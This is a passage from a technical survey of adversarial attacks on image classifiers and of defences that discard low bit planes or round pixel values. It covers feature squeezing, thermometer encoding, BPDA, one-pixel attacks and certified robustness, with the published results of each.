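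The measure can mistake regular patterns and flat areas for noise. Vertical stripes one pixel wide produce 56 changes along the rows and none down the columns, so they score 0.5, the same as typical noise. If the pixels of a plain wall vary between 127 and 128, all eight binary planes look like noise there, but overwriting the high ones would ruin the picture. Kawaguchi and Eason therefore convert the image to Gray code first, which leaves only plane 7 looking noisy on that wall.

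A busy high bit plane in an area that looks smooth misleads a steganographer, but it could be useful for studying truncation because it means that the pixels straddle a bin boundary and are therefore fragile. However, fragile pixels don't always produce a busy plane. If every pixel in a wall has the value 126, all of them are fragile, yet every plane has zero complexity there.

For a classifier that receives the full image, complexity indicates only where a change would go unnoticed. An attacker also needs the change to affect the label. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) combined the two requirements in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*. They estimated how much distortion a change to each pixel would cause, an idea that *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes as common to all modern steganography. In one version, the estimated distortion from changing pixel i by ℓ levels is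 ℓ²/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is an estimate of the local variance. The same change therefore has a lower estimated distortion in foliage than in clear sky.

Let gᵢ be the strength with which raising pixel i pushes the classifier towards the wrong label, and let λ set how much the attacker values fooling the classifier over staying hidden. The attacker then minimizes

ℓ²/σᵢ² − λ · gᵢ · ℓ,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

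ℓ = λ · gᵢ · σᵢ² / 2.

Bonnet and colleagues round this to a whole number, keep it close to the change that an ordinary attack made at that pixel, and search for the smallest λ that still fools the classifier. Before the rounding and limits, a pixel with a variance of 100 changes 25 times as much as one with a variance of 4 and the same gradient. A pixel with a zero gradient doesn't change, even in a heavily textured area. Bit-plane complexity could at best replace the variance, since both tend to be high in textured areas, but the gradient has to come from the classifier.

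*IAP* (2025) uses a similar combination to place nearly invisible patches. It uses Grad-CAM to find the areas that matter for the classification. Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat map of the evidence for a label, using gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. A second map accounts for how easily people notice changes at each location.

### Regions of importance and regions of attack

Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020), in *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, wanted to separate the pixels that a classifier uses from those that an attacker changes. If some pixels serve only the attacker, a defender could blank them at little cost. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to distinguish two classes at a time, and attacked it with FGSM. They worked with pairs because they expected images to follow a characteristic path from one class to another. Their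 method has five steps:

1. Find each image's region of importance. A class activation map projects the features in the network's last layers back onto the image, and pixels above a threshold belong to the region.
2. Find its region of attack, which consists of the pixels that FGSM altered by more than a second threshold.
3. Overlay the two regions to sort the pixels into four sets.
4. Combine the maps of all images in a class and extract a single mask of pixels that are vulnerable but unimportant.
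5. Set the masked pixels to 0 or 1 (black or white), then measure accuracy with and without a new FGSM attack.

| | Inside the region of attack | Outside the region of attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the region of importance** | Important and vulnerable | Important, not vulnerable |
| **Outside the region of importance** | Vulnerable but unimportant (blanked) | Neither |

The two regions looked different. Their structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, averaged between 0.19 and 0.30 for single images and was below 0.1 for the combined maps of whole classes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that combining maps makes sense only if the objects are in about the same place in every image.

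The results of blanking were mixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first class in each pair is the true one.

| True class → attacker's class | Clean | Clean, blanked | Attacked | Blanked, then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0 → 1 | 100 | 93.75 | 90.62 | 100 |
| MNIST: 1 → 0 | 100 | 96.88 | 96.85 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST: trousers → pullover | 100 | 96.88 | 90.62 | 90.62 |
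| Fashion-MNIST: pullover → trousers | 100 | 96.88 | 96.85 | 100 |
| Cats → dogs | 98.97 | 85.35 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Dogs → cats | 99.87 | 99.89 | 7.37 | 2.67 |
| Malaria: parasitized → uninfected | 99.79 | 99.68 | 5.85 | 46.11 |
| Malaria: uninfected → parasitized | 99.21 | 99.56 | 7.55 | 45.06 |

The success was on Malaria, a set of cell images, where accuracy under attack rose by about 40 percentage points in both directions and clean accuracy hardly changed. But 46% accuracy is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

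Blanking did not help with photographs of cats and dogs. Accuracy on attacked dog images fell from 7.37% to 2.67%. For cats, the mask lowered clean accuracy by more than 13 points and left accuracy under attack at about 3.5%.

On the two MNIST-style datasets, the attack had little effect to begin with, since VGG16 still labelled more than 90% of the attacked images correctly. Nearly all these accuracies match multiples of 1/32, which suggests test sets of about 32 images, where each image changes the accuracy by about three percentage points. Small samples may also explain why accuracy on blanked images of the digit 0 was higher under attack (100%) than without one (93.75%).

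The design has several weaknesses as a defence:

- Each mask belongs to one true class, so the defender must know the answer before choosing the mask. A mask could also raise accuracy simply by pushing the network towards its own class. Putting each class's mask on images of the other class would test this, but the published results include no such comparison.
- The experiment blanks first and attacks second. A deployed system would receive an image that someone had already attacked and blank it afterwards. An attacker who knew the mask would put the whole perturbation in the pixels that remain visible.
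- FGSM is a weak attack, and PGD might remove the gains on Malaria.
- Since ordinary FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the same amount, the size of the change hardly distinguishes one pixel from another. A version that scales each change by its gradient would give a more meaningful region of attack.

The method also works on whole pixels, so blanking a pixel removes all eight of its planes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not try a bit-plane version, which could clear only the low bits in the vulnerable area and keep the coarse structure. This might avoid the loss on clean cat images.

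Their approach assumes that much of the weakness lies outside the important region. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence against this in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*. They translated a small MNIST network into an ordinary program. For each of an image's 784 pixels, they then used a constraint solver to look for a new value of that pixel alone that would change the label while the same internal units stayed active. They also ranked pixels by importance, multiplying each pixel's value by its weight in the network's output for the chosen label.

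The ten images tested contained 126 attackable pixels, between 1 and 47 per image. Almost half of these, 60, were among the top 5% of pixels by importance, about ten times the number expected by chance. Blanking only unimportant pixels would have left those 60 in place. However, this evidence is narrow because it comes from only ten digits and a network with 92% accuracy.

*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) divides a photograph into superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random sets of patches, records the classifier's confidence each time, and then perturbs the patches that most support the label. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack fooled the Inception-V3 network 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those used to find the patches. The next most query-efficient method tested needed 383. This result also suggests that important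 regions are often good places to attack, at least when the attacker is allowed to concentrate the perturbation there.

### Searching for vulnerable pixels

A one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour, so its results are easy to map. Su and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Morshed, Islam and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of it in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) and criticized the field for using too few kinds of data and relying too much on toy benchmarks.

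The original attack uses differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. To make a new candidate v, the search takes three existing ones and computes

v = z₁ + W · (z₂ − z₃),

where W sets the step size. It may then mix v with an older candidate, and it keeps whichever of the two lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label more. Over time the population gathers around one or two very effective pixels. That is fine for an attack, but it makes a poor map.

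Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, changed the scoring to keep the candidates apart. In their Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack (VrdAttack), a candidate with raw score F receives the shared score

F′ = F / Σ sh(d),

where the sum runs over the whole population and d is the distance to each candidate. The function sh(d) is 1 − d/γ for distances below a radius γ and 0 beyond it. They set γ to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet.

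Suppose two candidates each have a raw score of 0.9 and sit one pixel apart, with γ = 4. Each score is divided by 1.75, which is 1 for the candidate itself plus 0.75 for its neighbour, so each shared score is about 0.51. An isolated candidate with a raw score of 0.6 now ranks higher because its score isn't reduced. After each round, VrdAttack pools the old and new candidates and discards the half with the lowest shared scores, but it always keeps the candidate with the best raw score. At the end, it tests every remaining candidate and marks the pixels that fooled the network, shaded by how far confidence in the true label fell.

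Zhao and colleagues compared one run of VrdAttack (200 candidates, 100 rounds) with ten runs of the original attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The pixel counts are averages over the images on which the attack succeeded.

| Network | Images fooled, VrdAttack | Vulnerable pixels, VrdAttack | Images fooled, original | Vulnerable pixels, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 28.4% | 37.3 | 27.2% | 1.3 |
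| Network in Network | 32.6% | 40.8 | 32.0% | 1.9 |
| VGG16 | 60.2% | 41.7 | 58.4% | 2.7 |

VrdAttack fooled about as many images but found 15 to 29 times as many vulnerable pixels per image, in roughly a ninth of the time. Zhao and colleagues also ran a small search at every pixel in turn. This took twice as many predictions as VrdAttack and found fewer vulnerable pixels, 23.3 on average for ResNet18. Both searches can miss pixels, so an unmarked pixel isn't necessarily safe.

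On ImageNet the weaknesses are much sparser. VrdAttack fooled ResNet50 on 10.7% of images and found an average of 21.6 vulnerable pixels in those images, out of 50,176 each. Allowing a patch of 4 by 4 pixels raised the success rate to 28% but made the map coarser.

Many vulnerable pixels lie outside the object. Zhao and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds with a segmentation program and some manual correction. For ResNet18, 60.6% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images had at least one vulnerable background pixel, and the background contained 29.2% of all vulnerable pixels. Changing a vulnerable background pixel cut the network's confidence in the true label by 58.3 points on average, compared with 74.1 for one on the object. Vulnerable backgrounds were especially common in images of planes, birds and ships. In a sample of training images, 81% of the planes appeared with sky and 90% of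 the ships with sea, so the networks had probably learned to use the background as evidence.

Other studies have also found that the weak points are scattered. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched segmented images one region at a time and found vulnerable points in several regions of the same image. They also found that robustness varied with how much meaningful content a region held. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the vulnerable areas are mainly in or around the object, which is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most vulnerable pixels are on it.

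Some evidence also supports mapping blocks instead of single pixels. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a successful change often still works when moved to a nearby pixel. It attributes this to a weakness in receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed individual units in the network.

Adversarial training shrinks the vulnerable regions. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 with PGD and with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The share of images that VrdAttack could fool fell from 28.4% to 14.0% with PGD and 9.7% with TRADES. The background's share of the vulnerable pixels rose from 29.2% to 49.2% and 53.6% respectively, and they suggest training with larger perturbations there. The number of vulnerable background pixels still fell. Multiplying the reported averages gives roughly 3.1 per tested image before adversarial training,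 2.0 after PGD training and 0.9 after TRADES. The background's share rose because the number of vulnerable pixels on the object fell by a larger proportion.

These maps don't apply directly to attacks that can change each pixel only slightly. A one-pixel attack may change a value from 20 to 240, which flips plane 7 and survives any truncation. If each pixel can change by at most 8 levels, altering that same pixel alone might be harmless, but altering thousands of pixels that VrdAttack leaves unmarked could be dangerous.

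### How much the image alone can reveal

A map based on bit planes alone is the same for every classifier, but the vulnerable pixels differ between classifiers. When Zhao and colleagues compared their three CIFAR-10 networks, only 5.4% to 7.9% of the vulnerable pixels were the same for any two networks, and 1.2% for all three. Part of this mismatch arose because the search missed some vulnerable pixels, and comparing two runs on the same network would show how much. Unless the missed pixels explain most of the mismatch, no map made from the image alone can predict individual vulnerable pixels well.

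Larger regions may be more predictable, and work on adversarial patches gives a rough idea of how much. These patches are small, conspicuous pictures designed to fool a classifier wherever they appear. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made patches at every second pixel position across ImageNet photographs and recorded ResNet-50's predictions. One 50-pixel-wide patch fooled the network on 84% of the photographs when placed at the most damaging position in each. A patch 10 pixels wide, about 0.2% of the image, fooled it on 69%.

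Kimhi and colleagues then tried to choose the position without using the attacked network. They used a segmentation program to find the object and put the patch where it covered the most of it. With the 50-pixel patch, this fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of images, compared with 39% for random positions. That gain was only about a sixth of the gain from using the most effective positions. Most of those positions were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable.

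No published study appears to use bit planes directly to predict where an attack will succeed. The nearest recent work uses them to detect AI-generated pictures. *LOTA* (2025) combines the three lowest planes of each colour channel into a noise image and selects a patch of it for a classifier to examine. *RAID* (2026) reverses the order of the planes, giving plane k the weight 2⁷⁻ᵏ, so that faint irregularities in the low planes dominate the picture. Both methods detect a generator's traces, which may not be in the regions where a classifier is weak. The link between bit-plane complexity and attackable regions therefore remains an inference.

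A simple experiment could test whether complex regions of the bit planes are easier to attack. A CIFAR-10 image divides into 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A researcher could rank the blocks by complexity in each plane, confine PGD to the top four, and compare its success with that of the same attack on four random blocks and on the four with the largest gradients. The experiment would have to cover several networks and separate the effect of texture from that of position, because complex blocks often lie on the object, and a complexity map could appear to work only because it located the object.

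## Discarding low planes before classification

Vulnerable pixels differ between classifiers, so a defender may prefer to coarsen the whole image, which requires no map of those pixels. The simplest version applies the truncation T described earlier and passes the result to a trained classifier f, so the system outputs f(T(x)). This takes almost no computation, works with any network and requires no retraining.

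Most published tests round to the nearest level instead. To keep i bits, they scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and compute

R(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · x) / (2ⁱ − 1).

Rounding to three bits gives eight levels spread from black to white, about 36 grey levels apart. A pixel of 181 becomes 182, whereas truncation would lower it to 160. Rounding therefore preserves the overall brightness, which helps a network that has only seen ordinary images. It doesn't remove the fragile pixels, because there are still seven bin boundaries, near 18, 55, 91, 128, 164, 200 and 237, and a budget of 8 can still move 112 of the 256 values across a boundary. With one bit, rounding and truncation put the boundary in the same place, between 127 and 128.

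### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used rounding mainly to detect attacks. Their system runs the classifier twice, on the original image and on a rounded ("squeezed") copy, and adds up the differences between the two lists of class probabilities:

score = Σ |fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(R(x))|, with j running over the classes.

The score is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 2 if each gives all its probability to a different class. Suppose a network gives an attacked panda image a 0.90 probability of being a gibbon, 0.08 of being a panda and 0.02 of being anything else. For the rounded copy, these probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60, and the system rejects the image if its threshold is below 1.60. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them scored above it.

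Rounding works as a defence only if it undoes the attack without changing the predictions on clean images. Xu and colleagues tested both requirements with up to eleven attacks on 100 images from each dataset. None of the attacks was designed to account for the rounding. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are averages over the attacks.

| Dataset and bits kept | Clean, full image | Clean, rounded | Attacked, full image | Attacked, rounded |
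|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.43 | 99.33 | 13.00 | 62.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 bits | 94.84 | 94.55 | 2.27 | 20.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.84 | 93.11 | 2.27 | 44.82 |
| ImageNet, 5 bits | 69.70 | 69.40 | 2.78 | 30.56 |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 69.70 | 68.00 | 2.78 | 52.11 |

Results for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On CIFAR-10, reducing images to four bits restored accuracy to 84% under a Carlini and Wagner attack that searches for the smallest total squared change, but only to 21% under FGSM. On MNIST, rounding to one bit did nothing against a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that changes a few pixels drastically, because such changes flip plane 7.

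Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and its multi-step version resisted squeezing because they make larger changes, but their measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, the multi-step attack made smaller changes, both in total and at any single pixel, than the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the largest change per pixel. Yet squeezing to four bits restored accuracy to only 29% against the multi-step attack, compared with 69% or more against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

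For detection, Xu and colleagues combined rounding with two kinds of smoothing and took the highest score. One, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window. The other averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

| Dataset | Attacks detected by rounding alone (best setting) | By a 2 × 2 median filter alone | By the joint detector | Clean images the joint detector flagged |
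|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.3% (1 bit) | 86.8% | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.6% (4 bits) | 83.6% | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 75.1% (3 bits) | 81.6% | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the median filter accounted for nearly all of the detection. Rounding to one bit detected only 1.3% of attacks, because it changed the predictions on clean images so much that the threshold had to be set at 1.9997 out of a maximum of 2. The joint detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would flag about 58 clean images for every attack it caught.

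These rates are now of historical interest, since they were measured against attackers who didn't know about the detector. Xu and colleagues advised against using rounding as the only defence, because a plain grey image with pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 can round to any black-and-white picture.

### Entropy before and after truncation

A later method, the entropy-based detector, doesn't compare predictions at all. Entropy measures how widely the pixel values are spread over the possible levels:

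H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the image's values that equal i. The detector computes H for the image and for a copy with fewer bits, and it flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that an attack introduces new pixel values, which raise the entropy, and that reducing the bit depth merges them again. An adversarial example should therefore lose more entropy than a clean image. The designers reported detection rates above 99% on CIFAR-10 and above 98% on ImageNet, with few false alarms.

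Much of this signal may come from the way the attacks store their images. An attack program works with decimal numbers, so its output can contain values that no 8-bit file can hold, and the detector is based on the observation that attacked images had more than 256 different values. For example, FGSM with a budget of 0.01, or 2.55 grey levels, splits every original value v into v − 2.55 and v + 2.55, and none of the new values coincide. If both directions are equally common at every brightness, the entropy rises by exactly one bit.

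Saving the image as an 8-bit file makes each change exactly 3 levels. A pixel raised from 100 and one lowered from 106 both become 103, and in an image with a smooth histogram nearly all of the extra entropy disappears. The detector measures how much the entropy falls when k planes are discarded. For an 8-bit image, attacked or not, that drop can't exceed k bits, because each bin merges only 2ᵏ values. Xu and colleagues converted their attacked images to 8 bits before testing, and a fair test of the entropy detector would have to do the same.

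### Searching around the rounding step

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of how it worked. Rounding gave their optimizer no gradient to follow, so they ran it on the network without the rounding step and minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′),

where J is a penalty for failing to fool the network and c sets its weight. After every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the network mislabelled the rounded copy. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

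The attack found an adversarial example for every MNIST image tested, even with only one bit left. At one bit, the mean distortion was 3.86, compared with 1.38 without the defence, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. A distance of 3.86 is equivalent to changing about 60 of the 784 pixels by half the brightness range, and 1.38 to changing about eight. The mean distortion fell to 1.69 at two bits and to 1.43 at three, which is hardly more than without the defence.

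On CIFAR-10 with rounding to three bits, the attack again succeeded on every image, but its mean distortion was 0.945, roughly four times the 0.214 measured without rounding. A person would still not notice the larger perturbation, which would change each value by about 4.3 grey levels instead of 1 if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values.

He and colleagues also defeated a detector that combined rounding with a 2 × 2 median filter. They took gradients from the unsqueezed and smoothed copies, and accepted an image only if its detection score, which also used the rounded copy, stayed below 0.3076. The mean distortion rose to 4.76 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, lower than the 0.945 for rounding alone, although evading the detector generally requires fooling the network both with and without rounding. The search against rounding alone must therefore have missed smaller perturbations,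 so 0.945 overstates the protection. On average, the attacked CIFAR-10 images scored as less suspicious than clean ones, at 0.168 against 0.225.

Xu and colleagues responded by running this attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold of 0.0029. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% when the attacker had to produce the least likely label. Many of the images were distorted enough to look suspicious to a person. Xu and colleagues then clipped each pixel's change to 0.3, and the success rate fell to at most 1%. But a real attacker would search within that limit from the start, which this attack did not do.

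Randomly moving the black-and-white cutoff around 0.5 lowered the 68% to 17%. An attack that accounted for three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%, with larger distortions. All these tests used MNIST, where rounding works best.

### Giving the attack a usable gradient

He and colleagues' method depends on the optimizer happening upon an image that still works after rounding. BPDA makes the search more direct. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss of a truncating classifier is

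∇ₓL(f(T(x))) = T′(x) · ∇L(f(z)), taken at z = T(x).

The first factor is zero inside every bin, so BPDA replaces it with 1 and keeps the second, which describes how the network responds. The attacker truncates the image, computes the network's gradient at the truncated image, and uses that gradient to change the original.

Suppose the defence keeps three planes, the budget is 8, and a pixel has the value 121, which truncates to 96. If the network's gradient points towards a brighter pixel, PGD with a step of 2 moves it to 123, 125 and 127 without changing the network's input. The fourth step takes the pixel to 129, so its truncated value jumps to 128 and the loss changes. A pixel that starts at 110 can only reach 118, which still truncates to 96, but moving it doesn't harm the attack.

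Athalye and colleagues stress that the real rounding must stay in the forward pass. When they used the smooth approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against some defences and useless against others, because it targeted a different classifier. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack, since its gradients are approximate.

Guo and colleagues tested five image transformations as defences on ImageNet, including bit-depth reduction. Athalye and colleagues later bypassed both bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression by using the identity function as the stand-in. Against the strongest of the five transformations, they combined BPDA with averaging over the defence's random choices, which cut accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

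Other stand-ins follow the staircase more closely. Chen and colleagues replaced each rounded value with a weighted average of all the levels c₁, c₂, … :

g(x) = Σ cₜ · e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σ e^(−α|x − cₜ|).

The nearest levels get the most weight, and a larger α brings the curve closer to the true staircase. The curve is steepest midway between two levels, at the bin boundary, so its gradient gives extra weight to the pixels that small changes can most easily move into another bin.

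### Thermometer encoding

In 2018 Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, a more elaborate way to divide brightness into levels. It turns a pixel value x between 0 and 1 into a row of l bits, where bit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brighter pixel has more ones, like the rising column in a thermometer.

Ordinary rounding still gives the network a single number for each pixel, which the first layer multiplies by a weight. A thermometer code gives each threshold its own weight, so the first layer's response to brightness can be any step function with steps at those thresholds. The designers hoped this would break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Crossing one threshold also changes only one bit of the code, whereas adding one to a binary number can change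 many bits.

Thermometer codes consist of zeros and ones, so PGD can't take small steps through them. Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA) was designed to search over the codes themselves. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. After adversarial training with seven steps of LS-PGA, it kept 80%, far more than ordinary adversarial training had achieved.

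Athalye and colleagues noticed one of their warning signs in the published results. A black-box attack, which used adversarial examples made on a different network, had cut the 80% model's accuracy to 67%.

They attacked the encoding with BPDA. In the backward pass they replaced bit k with

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1),

which is 0 up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
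|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training without the encoding | – | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection, and accuracy was only 1% even at half the budget. With adversarial training, the network with encoding did worse than one without it. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, a weak attack that did not prepare the network for attacks like BPDA. The masked gradients thus misled the designers during both training and testing.

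### When pixel values form clusters

BPDA showed that rounding fails on many datasets but didn't explain why it works so well on MNIST. Chen and colleagues explained the difference with a simple model of an image. Each pixel starts at one of a few "true" values, which are at least Γ apart, and noise then moves it by at most Γ/8. The defender estimates the true values from the training images by picking the most common pixel value, removing everything close to it, and repeating.

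Let ν be the largest error in these estimates, and assume that Γ is more than 16ν. Chen and colleagues proved that an attacker with a budget of up to 5ν can't move any pixel to the wrong level. The noise contributes at most 2Γ/16 to a pixel's distance from its level, the attack less than 5Γ/16, and the estimation error less than Γ/16. The total is less than Γ/2, so the pixel is still closest to its own level. If Γ is 160 grey levels, for example, the noise can be as large as 20 and the budget can approach 50.

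The network must still classify images correctly when levels are off by up to ν. Rounding reduces the problem of resisting changes of 5ν to the easier one of resisting changes of ν, so it can't help a network that fails at the easier problem.

Without clusters, the defender has to choose between accuracy and robustness. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with single-pixel images whose brightness range consists of many narrow intervals that alternate between two classes. A few widely spaced levels merge intervals from both classes, which makes accurate classification impossible. Separating the intervals requires levels so close together that a small change moves the pixel to the next level.

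MNIST comes close to the ideal case. In the median image, an attacker can move only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level, which gives 2⁴⁷ (about 10¹⁴) possible inputs to the network. For CIFAR-10 with a palette of 300 colours, the corresponding number is 300²⁷⁶, or about 10⁶⁸⁴.

When the number of possible inputs is small enough, a computer can check them all. If the network labels every one correctly, no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can succeed on that image. Chen and colleagues certified 96.43% of the MNIST test images this way at a budget of 0.1, slightly more than the 94.18% they cite for the best earlier method. At a budget of 0.3 they certified only 4.31%, mainly because most images had too many possible inputs to check.

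They also measured accuracy under BPDA. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, rounding to two levels raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 75.39% and that of an adversarially trained one from 92.72% to 97.32%. The results were worse on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same image format but more shades of grey. At a budget of only 0.1, rounding to two levels gave the ordinary network 38.07% robust accuracy and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 14 points. It also lowered the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 71.53% to 66.52%.

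The CIFAR-10 results below are percentages, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it. The attack budget was only 2 grey levels for the networks without adversarial training, and 8 for the adversarially trained network.

| Levels per channel | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, retrained on rounded images | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.3 / 18.1 | 80.4 / 46.4 | 74.6 / 34.3 |
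| 8 | 83.7 / 9.1 | 92.3 / 28.1 | 86.5 / 46.8 |
| 16 | 92.7 / 6.7 | 94.2 / 13.8 | 87.1 / 47.1 |
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0 / 4.2 | – | 87.3 / 45.5 |

Retraining helped considerably because the network no longer had to interpret unfamiliar images. But an attacker still needs few fragile pixels, as the row for two levels shows. At a budget of 2, only values from 126 to 129 are fragile, which would be about 48 of an image's 3,072 values if they were evenly spread. Changing such pixels cut the retrained network's accuracy from 80% to 46%. With adversarial training, rounding to 8 or 16 levels added less than two percentage points of robust accuracy.

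Choosing the levels to suit the data preserved more of the image but didn't make the network more robust. With 500 colours selected by Chen and colleagues' method, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 91.2% clean and 9.0% robust accuracy. With eight evenly spaced levels per channel, or 512 colours, it reached 83.7% and 9.1%.

Clustering may also explain why rounding values inside a network can shrink the effect of a small attack. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) rounded the outputs of a network's first layer to three bits and compared clean CIFAR-10 images with attacked ones. Rounding shrank the relative difference between them when the budget was small and enlarged it when the budget exceeded 3 grey levels. Truncating evenly spread values leaves the average change the same, so the shrinking needs another cause. The layer clips its outputs to between 0 and 6, so many are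 probably exactly 0, where rounding removes a small change.

Deeper layers amplify the perturbation, and rounding their activations then tends to enlarge it further. Lin and colleagues found that rounding activations to three bits lowered a network's accuracy under the FGSM attack from 39.3% to 14.1%, although the rounded network still labelled 92.8% of clean images correctly. They reversed this drop by training each layer not to amplify changes. The result matters for small devices, which often round activations to save computation.

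### A limit that applies to every classifier

The failures described so far belong to particular networks and defences. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit for any way of sorting images into classes. They consider all possible images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value, and any class that contains at most half of them. For every positive number c, fewer than a share 2e^(−2c²) of the images in the class can withstand all changes to

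2 + c · √h · n

of their values. In other words, most images in the class are a limited number of changes away from another class.

For CIFAR-10, n is 32 and h is 3. With the share set to 1%, c ≈ 1.63, and the formula gives about 92 changed values out of 3,072, or 3%. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it gives about 633 out of 150,528, or 0.4%. Larger images need changes to a smaller fraction of their values because the number of changes grows in proportion to n, while the number of values grows with n².

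The proof treats every possible image as a point and links two images if they differ in a single value. In this network, any set containing at most half of the points has most of its members near its edge. No one can prove a limit that grows more slowly with n, because a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and checks whether the image is brighter or darker than average comes within a constant factor of the proven limit.

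The theorem has less bearing on practical attacks than the paper's title suggests. Each of its 92 changes can span the full range from black to white, so a person could easily see them. Most of this literature instead limits how much each pixel can change. Under that limit, the formula allows a change of the whole brightness range, so it rules out nothing at a budget of 8. The theorem also counts all possible images, nearly all of which look like static, so a classifier could in principle be robust on every photograph without contradicting it.

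Dai and Gifford also showed that greater bit depth lowers the limit when one measures the size of a change by Euclidean distance. For every positive c, fewer than a share 2e^(−c²/2) of the images in the class can withstand all changes of size

c + 2 · n · √h / 2ᵇ.

As b grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving a constant that doesn't depend on image size. For a CIFAR-10 image and a share of 1%, the limit is about 3.7 at eight bits, 5.0 at six and 6.7 at five. At four bits or fewer, the first theorem gives the tighter limit, about 9.6.

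This does not support truncation, because b in the theorem is the bit depth of the images that an attacker may submit. A system that truncates its input still accepts 8-bit images, so f(T(x)) is a classifier of 8-bit images and the limit remains 3.7. The CIFAR-10 attacks by He and colleagues had a mean distortion of 0.945, far below all these limits.

### Attacks made on another network

Low-bit inputs offer more protection when the attacker has no access to the defended network and must attack a similar one instead. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet18 networks on images with 1 to 8 bits per value. They measured how often an adversarial example made on one network also fooled another, counting only images that both had labelled correctly. Their attacks included PGD at a budget of 8/255, with BPDA to get past the rounding.

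Networks with one- or two-bit inputs were much harder to fool with adversarial examples made on other networks. On CIFAR-10, one-bit inputs improved accuracy by about 9% for attacks between a one-bit and a full-precision network. Examples made on a two-bit network fooled other networks much more often than examples made on other networks fooled the two-bit one. An attack on a full-precision network does not specifically target pixels whose values are near another network's rounding boundaries, so coarse rounding erases many of its changes. Networks with more than two input bits had little of this protection, and examples made on them transferred well to other networks.

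Ravikumar and colleagues used the result to build groups of networks that vote on the label. Attacks that average the networks' gradients are often weak against such groups, because the network with the largest gradients dominates the average. They therefore averaged only the signs of the gradients. Under this stronger attack, at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 grey levels), a group with full-precision, two-bit and one-bit inputs was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network alone, but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit network. These ratios suggest that the one-bit network was already about 6.5 times as robust as the full-precision one, so most of the gain came from the coarse input. Chen and colleagues' results for a budget of 2 grey levels show a similar pattern.

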